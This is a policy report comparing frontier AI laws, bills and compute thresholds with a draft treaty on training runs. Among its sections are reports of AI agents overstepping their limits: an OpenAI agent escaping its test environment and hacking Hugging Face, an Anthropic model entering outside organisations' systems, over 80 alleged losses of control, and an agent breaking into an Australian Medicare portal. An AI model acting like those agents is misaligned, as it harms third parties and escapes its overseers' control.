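SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord on superintelligence with Trump on 29 September. Trump has called it "morally binding", as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that follows up on the accord. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gives it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology.

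One of its vice chairs is building a system for companies to warn the government early about security breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's safeguards). Its leaders have told companies they will not tolerate "delayed notification", but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting.

The accord contained four commitments but no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the White House published on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

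These pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The federal audits could begin a year before the ones Illinois requires, but Illinois can fine a company that skips its audit. Companies outside the accord, including Microsoft and Amazon, have not made these pledges.

### Why critics call it a licence

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step does. He says the government sets the standards a model must meet, chooses who sees it early, and decides when the company may release it, and that companies cooperate because they saw what happened to Anthropic. Conner (2026) repeated the phrase "de facto" licensing in October in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare.

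People with different politics have reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, described the order in June as an involuntary preapproval regime in practice. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, called the result the worst kind of licensing because officials had acted arbitrarily and only after release.

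Under section 3(c) of the order, however, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing them. Conner sees a stark contradiction between this clause and the export controls that followed ten days later. The two may not strictly conflict, because the clause limits what the order itself authorises, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict a model under export law while the review remained formally voluntary.

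Conner is probably right about how the system felt to companies in the summer of 2026, but his evidence is two cases within a month. Only the second looks like a licence, because OpenAI held back a launch and went ahead once officials agreed. The first was closer to a recall. His claim would be easier to judge if a company had refused a request to delay, forcing officials to decide how to respond.

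Much else about the framework is unknown. Conner's open questions in October included which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether participating companies may still share models with foreign governments. The last question could matter a great deal for a treaty, because a company that had promised the NSA not to show a model to other governments could not also show it to international inspectors.

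The criteria are equally unclear. Five Democratic senators complained in August about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards, according to the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The order also offers no appeal. Under Section 5(c), it creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not rely on it in court to contest a designation or demand a decision, although the developer might have a claim under another law.

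### What the bills would change

Adam Schiff, one of those senators, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his press release on Targeted News Service. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared it with two House proposals, the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

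MONITOR is the only bill that Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing regime. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would test it. They see this as formalising what the Trump administration already does. The licence would apply at release, as China's does, so the developer could train the model before getting approval.

**The SAFE AI Act**, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would start review earlier. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal deployment as well as before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

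The draft's most unusual clause would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's model-testing body, set requirements for how companies develop frontier models. CAISI could require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and could require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

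Training compute is clearly an input to development, so CAISI might be able to use the same clause to keep a company's training runs below a fixed size. None of the other US laws or bills described here comes as close to a treaty limit on training. The clause's effect depends heavily on who sets the limit. If companies propose their own limits and CAISI can only enforce those, the clause would resemble California's rule that a company must follow its own framework.

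Under the draft, the Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. By comparison, the White House's December deadlines came eight months after the announcement of Mythos. The wording may also change, since Beyer said when announcing the outline that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

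**FRONTIER** is the least prescriptive of the three. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. She introduced the original in July with Jay Obernolte, a Republican who has not formally joined the new bill. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version would have required developers to publish a report on each new model by the time they deployed it, and to report critical safety incidents. The largest developers would also have dealt with independent, government-licensed verifiers, so the licensing requirement applied to verifiers rather than developers. The maximum penalty was $1 million per violation per day, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

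Under the July bill, the Commerce Secretary could also issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, even one that a company used only internally, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. The article expresses doubt that the bill did enough to set up the office that would carry it out.

Many campaigners see the revised bill's lack of standards as a serious omission. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and other groups told Senate leaders that any federal framework should, at a minimum, let the government rather than the companies set mandatory safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would meet that minimum.

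Senate negotiators have also drafted a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

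Amodei would also let the government block risky training, whereas MONITOR's approval requirement does not cover training. But the government could have that power without making developers wait for its decision before they train, and Amodei opposes a general pause.

None of the three bills is close to becoming law. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill of the 119th Congress, which ends in early January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce all three in the new Congress.

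### Would licensing protect the companies already on top?

Amodei, who heads a leading AI company, has asked for stricter rules. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December 2026 in *AI leaders beg*. He meant that the industry was shaping regulation for its own benefit.

The worry is that a licence burdens a newcomer more than an established company. A large developer already has lawyers, a testing team and other products to sell during the wait, while a start-up may have one model and be paying rent on its chips. The large developer is also more likely to have helped write the standards. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) report a related argument from people who would regulate uses of AI instead of models, that developers need freedom to experiment without burdensome licensing.

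One reply is to exempt small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that frontier AI statutes cover large developers, not particular models. The July version of FRONTIER did something similar by adding duties as developers got larger. Its tiers started at 10^26 operations, with further thresholds for revenue and spending, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. At the prices behind Epoch AI's estimate for the EU's threshold, a run of that size would cost hundreds of millions of euros. A company able to pay for that can also afford a safety review, though it may still struggle with the delay.

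Exempting small developers works for a domestic law, but much less well under the agreement by Scher and colleagues. That agreement covers even some university projects, so a state that exempted small developers would be in breach. It would also protect today's leading companies far more than MONITOR or SAFE would, because companies could keep using their existing large models while almost nobody could train a rival. Scher and colleagues could answer that preventing superintelligence justifies this protection, but it is still a real drawback, and companies that had fallen behind would complain to their governments.

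The objection is a good argument for published criteria, deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. The present system offers the public none of these, so the objection is a poor argument for keeping it. Conner warns that a president could secretly hold back one company's model while letting through a competitor's, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. Established companies with access to the White House are likely to cope with that better than newcomers.

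### The practice and the bills against the seven tests

The San Francisco company in the earlier example trains a frontier model from 1 March to 30 June 2027, lets its staff use it in July and releases it on 1 September. If it also planned to give the model to trusted partners on 15 August, the government's 30 days under the executive order would begin on 16 July at the earliest, more than two weeks after training ended.

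If MONITOR were in force, the company would need approval by 1 September. If the SAFE AI Act were fully in force, government evaluators would test the model before staff began using it in July. But if Congress passed that act on 1 March 2027, most of its provisions would take effect on 1 September 2028, a year after the release.

| Test | Current practice | MONITOR | SAFE AI draft | Revised FRONTIER |
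|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | No, since review comes close to release | No, since approval comes before release | Partly, with tests before internal use | No, with reports due by deployment in the July text |
| Content | Partly, through access to the model | Partly, through independent evaluation | Partly, through government testing | Partly, through independent evaluation |
| Permission | For release, in practice | For release | No general approval, but binding standards | No |
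| Power to stop | For release, through export controls and informal requests | For dangerous models | For dangerous models, and perhaps for training | For dangerous models |
| Coverage | Barely | Barely | Barely | Barely |
| Inspection | Partly, by consent | Partly, through private verifiers | Partly, through resident federal evaluators | Partly, through private verifiers |
| Onward reporting | No public provision | None announced | None announced | None announced |

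The SAFE AI draft does best on this table, although MONITOR has the clearer licence. The draft's evaluators would already work inside a company, so they could hear about a training run while engineers were still planning it. Congress could then require the company to give them its code and data and wait for their approval. With MONITOR, Congress would have to move the decision from release to the start of training, and the verifiers would need to learn to review training code as well as finished models.

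Resident evaluators would also help with inspection, because they would know the buildings and staff and could escort international inspectors. But they would still be federal employees, so another country might not trust their reports.

All four do badly on coverage because they target the most capable models. The July FRONTIER text, for example, applied from the same compute threshold as the state laws. The present framework is harder to compare, since it selects models by a secret measure of hacking ability. Even if the NSA shared its list of those models, a treaty office that counted FLOP could not tell from it which training runs had taken place.

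Even a treaty that required only declarations would need the kind of information that companies used to report under the 2023 order. Federal officials could have turned those reports of planned training runs into declarations. The administration's newer process gives officials deeper access to some models but no regular list of training runs.

### Could a treaty party rely on a voluntary, secret process?

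An American negotiator might argue that current practice would satisfy a treaty's licensing duty without a new statute. A treaty usually requires a result and leaves each state to choose how to achieve it. Within four weeks of the order, the government ended public access to a model and persuaded a company to postpone a launch. It also has classified tests and intelligence staff that few other countries could match. If the leading companies do what officials ask, other treaty members may not care whether a statute requires it.

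They would have reason to care as soon as a company refused and started a forbidden training run. Export controls might not help, because a company can train a model and use it at home without supplying it to any foreigner. The cases from the summer of 2026 concern access to finished models, so they do not show that officials could stop a training run.

Because the US review framework is unpublished, other treaty members would also be unable to compare the training runs they knew about with the ones Washington had reviewed. American senators have had trouble finding out how the framework works too. A government can keep the questions in a hacking test secret and still publish who has to take it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests classified tests and a public screen, based on compute or capability, that tells developers whether they face review. A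 public compute screen would let treaty members make the comparison.

The process may not last, either. Biden's reporting duty rested on an executive order, which the next president revoked less than 15 months later. A new president could likewise revoke Executive Order 14409 on the first day in office, so China would be taking a considerable risk if it stopped its own training runs in return for this process.

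The process could be enough for a political promise, such as the early exchange of notices between the United States and China that MIRI suggests. The White House could ask the six companies in the accord for their training plans and pass on a summary, if its confidentiality terms with them allowed it. A training run left out of the summary would be embarrassing, but it would not breach a treaty if the promise was not legally binding.

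A binding duty would need a statute, though much of the current practice could stay. The statute would have to require every developer above a published compute threshold to apply before training, forbid the training run until officials answered, and allow them to share the application abroad. The NSA could keep running its classified tests on finished models.

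## What the laws have produced in operation

None of the frontier AI laws now in force has produced a public count of large training runs, which is the first thing a treaty declaration would need. The European Commission probably holds the best data for one, because developers have had to notify it of their largest models since August 2025. China publishes the fullest figures, but they count approved services rather than training runs. In California, the most revealing number came from an investigation by the Attorney General. New York and Illinois have no operating record yet because their laws do not take effect until January 2027.

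### The EU: many questions, no published count

The European Commission's page for providers explains where to send notifications, but doesn't give the number received or the models they cover. The Commission's enforcement announcements don't give a number either, although the Act provides for a public list of models with systemic risk. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many developers have notified the Commission, or whether any have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP without doing so.

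The European Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice, but it doesn't say how many providers are relevant. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announces a list of more than 180 signatories, but that list is for a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to the Chinese publication Internet Law Review, but the Commission has not released the full list. The number of recipients is a poor guide to the number of notifications, since one provider may have several models above the threshold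 and another none.

In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report (2026), links them to two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An Anthropic model had got into the systems of three outside organisations. The AI Office thought the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. Virkkunen may have been describing the August requests rather than a second round.

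A Commission spokesperson warned on 11 September that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But the only publicly known steps so far are questions, with no evaluation, recall or fine.

Companies may be able to challenge even the questions, because lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The OpenAI models were still experimental, so the Act's research exemption may apply. A treaty on training would depend on information from the experimental stage, so the companies' willingness to answer matters more for a treaty than the number of letters sent.

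### California: what companies filed and what the state had to demand

In May 2026, more than four months after S.B. 53 took effect, OpenAI published the framework that the law requires. In it, the company commits to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. In September, the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had released several models, including GPT-6 Astra, without publishing any tiers.

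OpenAI told Fortune it was confident that it complied. It had assessed Astra under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and given it the highest rating for hacking ability, but according to the Midas Project, that policy has no rating for loss of control. A treaty office would have trouble comparing companies using documents like these, because each company chooses its own scale and OpenAI was using two.

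The incident reports are confidential. Companies send them through a channel described on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and S.B. 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts them from public records requests. Legislators and the governor can receive them, possibly with redactions (CalMatters, 2025). There is no public count of the reports, but S.B. 53 requires Cal OES to produce an anonymised summary every year from January 2027, so the first totals may appear soon.

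Those totals could still miss the most serious cases. The state said the Hugging Face hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under S.B. 53, a loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. In August, OpenAI asked California to add rules to the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

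Officials therefore used their general powers instead. On 3 August, a coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation that month and served a subpoena at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in mid-November (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

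The California Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every case. It also alleges that the company responded to subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not S.B. 53. S.B. 53 might still play a part, because unfair competition claims in California can rest on a breach of another statute.

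That figure of 80 is the most informative number in California's record, but a treaty body could do little with it. The figure comes without a published definition of losing control, and without dates or model sizes. The state also had to start an investigation to get it.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out S.B. 53, describes the law as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. The report concludes that California will need to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and to build up its capacity to evaluate models. It considers some basic questions unsettled, including how officials should sort incident reports and how detailed a framework should be. The OpenAI case supports the conclusion about incident information, since the state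 had plenty of legal staff but still lacked a full list of what had happened.

California may change the law. Recommendations published on 18 November would widen incident reporting, replace company standards with state ones, and let the state order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would also require independent testing at every stage, including training. If legislators adopted the testing requirement, someone outside the company would have to know about a large training run while it was under way. No state law now ensures this.

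### China: the largest numbers, for a different thing

China's registration totals were 1,245 services and 955 *dengji* apps by the end of October 2026. These are good records by the standards of this field because the government holds them and publishes them within weeks.

The two figures count services and apps, however, not models. A company can run several registered services on one model, and the *dengji* apps all use models that are already registered. Adding the figures together would count some models several times and omit any model kept in-house.

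Algorithm filings are recorded separately from these totals and would help a treaty even less, because many concern news feeds and search rankings.

The published registration totals also count only successful applications. The regulator can leave an application open instead of refusing it, so even its own files may not show a clear refusal rate. Other treaty members could judge the review's strictness better from the number of applications delayed or withdrawn, or of companies penalised for launching early.

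### An OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts the government tabled in parliament, reports that it was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of a released product.

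| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
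| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public | 97 |

(A news agency report, ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), dates the breach to 18 July. The early morning of 19 June in Australia was still 18 June in California, so the month is probably a slip.)

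OpenAI sent its message to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws, and it does not appear to have done so to comply with any AI law. Australia has no frontier AI statute, though the government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. An inquiry is examining whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* discusses how criminal and privacy law might apply to such cases. A duty to report leaks of personal data would probably not have helped, because the government said the agent had not accessed any personal data.

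The foreign laws would not have done much better. Nobody was hurt, so the breach probably fell below California's reporting threshold, as the Hugging Face hack did. If it had qualified, and the 15-day deadline had run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to Australia. The report would have gone to the state's emergency office, with no duty to tell the Australian government. New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, but their definitions of an incident are close to California's.

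Under the EU's Code, signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so a report would have been due by 17 August. That deadline applies only if the AI Act covers an unreleased American model attacking an Australian website, which is at least as doubtful as its application to Hugging Face. China's registration rules plainly don't apply.

The Australian government first heard through an ordinary cybersecurity inbox, and its own AI Safety Institute was among the last to know. A treaty would improve notification with fairly little effort if it required each state to name a national authority with a published contact point, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must. A developer could not then plausibly say that it didn't know whom to tell.

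The first 54 days are the harder problem. A state can declare only what its developers know, and OpenAI seems not to have known for weeks what its own system had done. It found the breach only in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. Training runs are easier to declare, because a company can hardly overlook months of spending on computing. The Medicare case is therefore a stronger warning about incident reporting than about training declarations.

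### Who would read the reports

None of the EU, Californian or Chinese announcements described here gives a staff number or budget for the people who would handle treaty declarations. The European Commission says its AI Office can draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which first met in the summer of 2026, and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. The panel is advisory, so its size does not show how many officials can read notifications or test models full time. The AI Office has also opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models, and these could help it find developers that failed to notify.

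California has not published the number of AI staff at its Office of Emergency Services. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, has moved there, while other contributors have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI, so the office is competing with the companies for a small group of specialists. The complaint against OpenAI lists eight state lawyers besides Bonta, which gives some idea of how much work one contested case takes.

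California is trying to get more of the technical work done outside government. Two recent laws support this. S.B. 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and A.B. 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors. The Governor has ordered agencies to speed both up.

### What a treaty office could use

| Record | Complete? | Comparable between countries? | Timely? | In government hands? |
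|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notifications | Unknown, and nothing required below 10^25 FLOP | Yes, through the compute estimates | Around the start of training | Yes, but no count published |
| EU information requests | More than 30 providers, full list unpublished | No | Sent after the incidents | Yes |
| California's frameworks | Unknown | No, since companies set their own scales | Not tied to a training run | Yes, and public |
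| California's incident reports | Only incidents that meet a narrow definition | Partly, with New York and Illinois from 2027 | Up to 15 days after discovery | Yes, but confidential |
| OpenAI's losses of control | No, according to the state | No | Only after an investigation | The total, without full details |
| China's registrations | Approved public services only | No, since they count services | After training | Yes, and public |

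Some of these gaps may be due to the laws' age. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers for four months, and California's first annual summary is not yet due, so it is too early to infer much from the absence of fines. Other gaps come from the wording of the rules, and time alone will not close them. China's register does not count training runs, and California's reports on loss of control leave out incidents without injuries.

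The EU's notifications are the only records here that could become treaty declarations with modest changes. The Commission would need permission to send them abroad and a way to find developers that had not notified it. It could compare its files with outside estimates of the compute used to train known models, but that would not reveal models that developers had kept secret.

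## Which models and companies each threshold catches

A training run can break the agreement by Scher and colleagues yet be too small for any existing law to require a report. The agreement's ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, while the EU requires notification only above 10^25 and the US state laws start at 10^26. The laws also differ in how they count compute, and the American revenue test exempts some developers from most duties however much compute they use for training.

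### The thresholds and what counts towards them

| | Threshold in FLOP | Developer's own later training | Synthetic data | Distillation | Changes by another company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | 10^22 for report and approval, 10^24 for the ban, 10^23 for the ban on post-training | Counts as a separate run | Apparently not counted | Only the new model's training counts | Covered like any other run |
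| EU | 10^23 for general-purpose models, 10^25 for systemic risk | Counts | Counts towards 10^25 if the data is private | The larger model's training doesn't count | Covered above about a third of the original compute |
| California, New York, Illinois | 10^26, plus revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Counts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Probably covered only if that company itself uses more than 10^26 |
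| South Korea | 10^26, plus other conditions | Counts | Not specified in the Act | Not specified in the Act | Not specified in the Act |
| China | None | – | – | – | – |

South Korea's figure comes from the enforcement decree under its AI Basic Act. China's rules depend on whether a service is open to the public, so they need no compute threshold.

The EU and the US states count post-training toward the total, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. New York's total includes the original run and any later modifications, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and California's law explicitly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Scher and colleagues treat post-training as a separate run with its own, lower limit. Article IV doesn't specify whether successive runs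 add up, so a developer might split a large improvement into several runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP. Each run would still need approval, so inspectors might notice the pattern.

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has generated. The European Commission (2025) counts the computation used to generate private synthetic data towards the 10^25 threshold, even if the developer discards some of the data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. A company close to the threshold could perhaps lower its total by publishing its synthetic data. The 10^23 threshold covers only computation that directly updates the model's parameters. The draft treaty defines a training run in much the same way, so it seems to leave out data generation.

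In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one and can acquire much of its ability at a far lower cost. The European Commission does not count the computation that trained the larger model toward the smaller model's total. New York's original law, by contrast, covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the smaller model cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act*. The amended definition that Morrison Foerster describes has no such rule.

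A company that modifies someone else's model heavily enough to fall under the EU rules has a lighter duty than the original developer. It must document only its own changes and the new training data, as the European Commission explains.

Chips can calculate with more or less precise numbers, and the EU and the treaty count these operations differently. The European Commission counts every operation equally. Scher and colleagues also convert the total into 16-bit operations, a common format in AI, and use whichever figure is higher. If one 32-bit operation converted into two 16-bit ones, a run of 6 × 10^23 32-bit operations would count as 1.2 × 10^24 under the treaty, and the treaty would ban it. The EU would still count it as 6 × 10^23.

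None of these totals includes inference, the computation that a finished model uses to answer questions. *Beyond Training* (2026) found no duty tied to inference in any of the threshold rules it compared, although models often answer better when they compute for longer. It cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways developers could reach frontier abilities while staying under a training threshold: using unusually large amounts of inference, fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding an existing model.

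### How many models are above each threshold

Epoch AI searched for models above 10^25 FLOP among recent releases, on benchmark leaderboards and among the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. It found 33 models from 12 developers, the newest from mid-2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Three of the developers are Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu), and one is the Saudi oil company Aramco.

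| Threshold | Known models by mid-2025 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | At least 324 | – |
| 10^24 | 50 to 100 | – |
| 10^25 | 33, and possibly 22 more | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26 | 2 | About 30 by the start of 2027; 45 to 148 by the end of 2028 |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives the count for 10^23 and the forecast for 2027. Scher and colleagues give the count for 10^24. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives the forecasts for 2028, which are 90% ranges.

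Epoch AI has high-precision estimates for only nine of the 33 models. Where a company published too little, Epoch mostly inferred the compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute was known, the average error was a factor of 2.2, which can easily move a model across a threshold. For example, the method put Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. In Epoch's wider database, the records marked "confident" may be wrong by a factor of three and the speculative ones by a factor of 30.

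The two models above 10^26 were xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, though the estimate for Opus 4 is speculative. There are surely more by now. Epoch AI forecasts about 30 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its slow scenario and 80 in its fast one, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Steady growth between those dates would give roughly 120 at the end of 2028, which is within the range in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, so the two forecasts broadly agree. The compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it takes about 17 months to grow tenfold, which is the gap between one threshold in the table and the next.

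These counts cover only published models. A treaty would count training runs, including failed and undisclosed ones, so its office would have more to process than the table shows.

The number of companies the laws cover is harder to determine. The EU Code's safety chapter was drafted on the assumption that about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Epoch's count of 12 developers falls within that range, though some may not offer their models in the EU. New York will have to publish a list of the large frontier developers that file disclosure statements, which should give an official count there from 2027.

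If 50 to 100 models exceeded 10^24 FLOP and 33 exceeded 10^25, roughly 17 to 67 models were large enough for the treaty's ban but too small for the EU's notification duty. Nearly all the models above 10^24 FLOP were too small for the American laws.

### Four training runs under every regime

The table assumes that each developer offers its model in the EU and operates in the three US states. In every row, China requires no report on the training run, but a company needs approval before offering the model to the public on the mainland.

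| Training run | Draft treaty | EU | US states | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^22 FLOP | Report and approval | Normally nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| DeepSeek-R1, about 4 × 10^24 | Banned | General-purpose model, but no notification | Nothing | Nothing |
| 4.8 × 10^25 | Banned | Notification | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2 × 10^26, by a company with $300 million in revenue | Banned | Notification | Basic transparency and incident reports | Covered if it meets the other conditions |

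**A run of 5 × 10^22 FLOP** would take about five weeks on 16 H100 chips and could produce a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 2.8 trillion tokens. A university group might do this, and its government would not learn of the run through any of the laws.

DeepSeek made **DeepSeek-R1** by further training its earlier V3 model. Scher and colleagues estimate about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 and 4 × 10^24 for R1 in total, so the further training took roughly 10^24. Erben and colleagues cite a share of 20%, which would make it 8 × 10^23 of R1's total. If V3 had existed before the treaty took effect, the further training would have counted as post-training, and on either estimate it would have used at least eight times the limit.

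R1 exceeds the EU's 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models. But DeepSeek released it as open source, so the company probably doesn't have to give the AI Office technical documents unless the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk. R1 used 4% of the training compute at which the American laws begin to apply.

**The run of 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP** trains a model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens:

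6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This training run would use somewhat more compute than Llama 3.1 405B and 48 times the treaty's limit. A San Francisco company that carried it out would have to notify the European Commission but would have no obligation to California. The United States could then be in breach of the treaty because of a run that the Commission knew about but the US government didn't. The company could double the compute with further training before it came close to California's threshold.

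**The run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP** is above every compute threshold, but the company's revenue is below $500 million, so the company would be exempt from the duties on safety frameworks, registration and audits. The run would be 200 times the treaty's limit, and the company could finish it before any of the three states knew about it.

### Why revenue is a poor test for a treaty

The law firm Freshfields describes California's combination of compute and revenue thresholds as a way to cover a limited number of developers and match oversight to the scale of the risk. Revenue is easy to check from a company's accounts, but it measures last year's sales, which can have little relation to what the company is training now.

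A state laboratory has a budget instead of sales, so it could train a very large model and never count as a large developer. New companies can also escape the test for a while because the laws use sales from the previous calendar year. A company founded in January 2027 with billions of dollars from investors could not become a large developer before 2028. This worry is realistic because Grok-3, the first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data, came from xAI when the company was about two years old. If the laws had been in force then, xAI's status would have depended on its 2024 sales and on which of Elon Musk's other companies counted as affiliates.

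Counting affiliates' revenue stops a big company from avoiding the threshold by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. It helps less with a joint venture that no single partner controls, or a lab that has no revenue because its backers pay its costs. The test can also be too broad, since an oil company like Aramco would easily meet it without selling any AI.

The argument for the test is that it spares small firms, which would have to spend a much larger share of their income on frameworks, quarterly summaries and audits. This exemption is acceptable in a disclosure law, where the state loses only some information about a few companies, but not in a treaty, because one exempt company could carry out the training run that the other members had agreed to prevent.

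New York's original law had a better test, based on spending. It defined a large developer as a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models. This would probably have caught the company with $300 million in revenue, since a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP costs hundreds of millions of dollars at Epoch's estimated prices. But even a spending test would miss nearly everything the treaty covers, because a run of 10^24 FLOP costs far less than $100 million.

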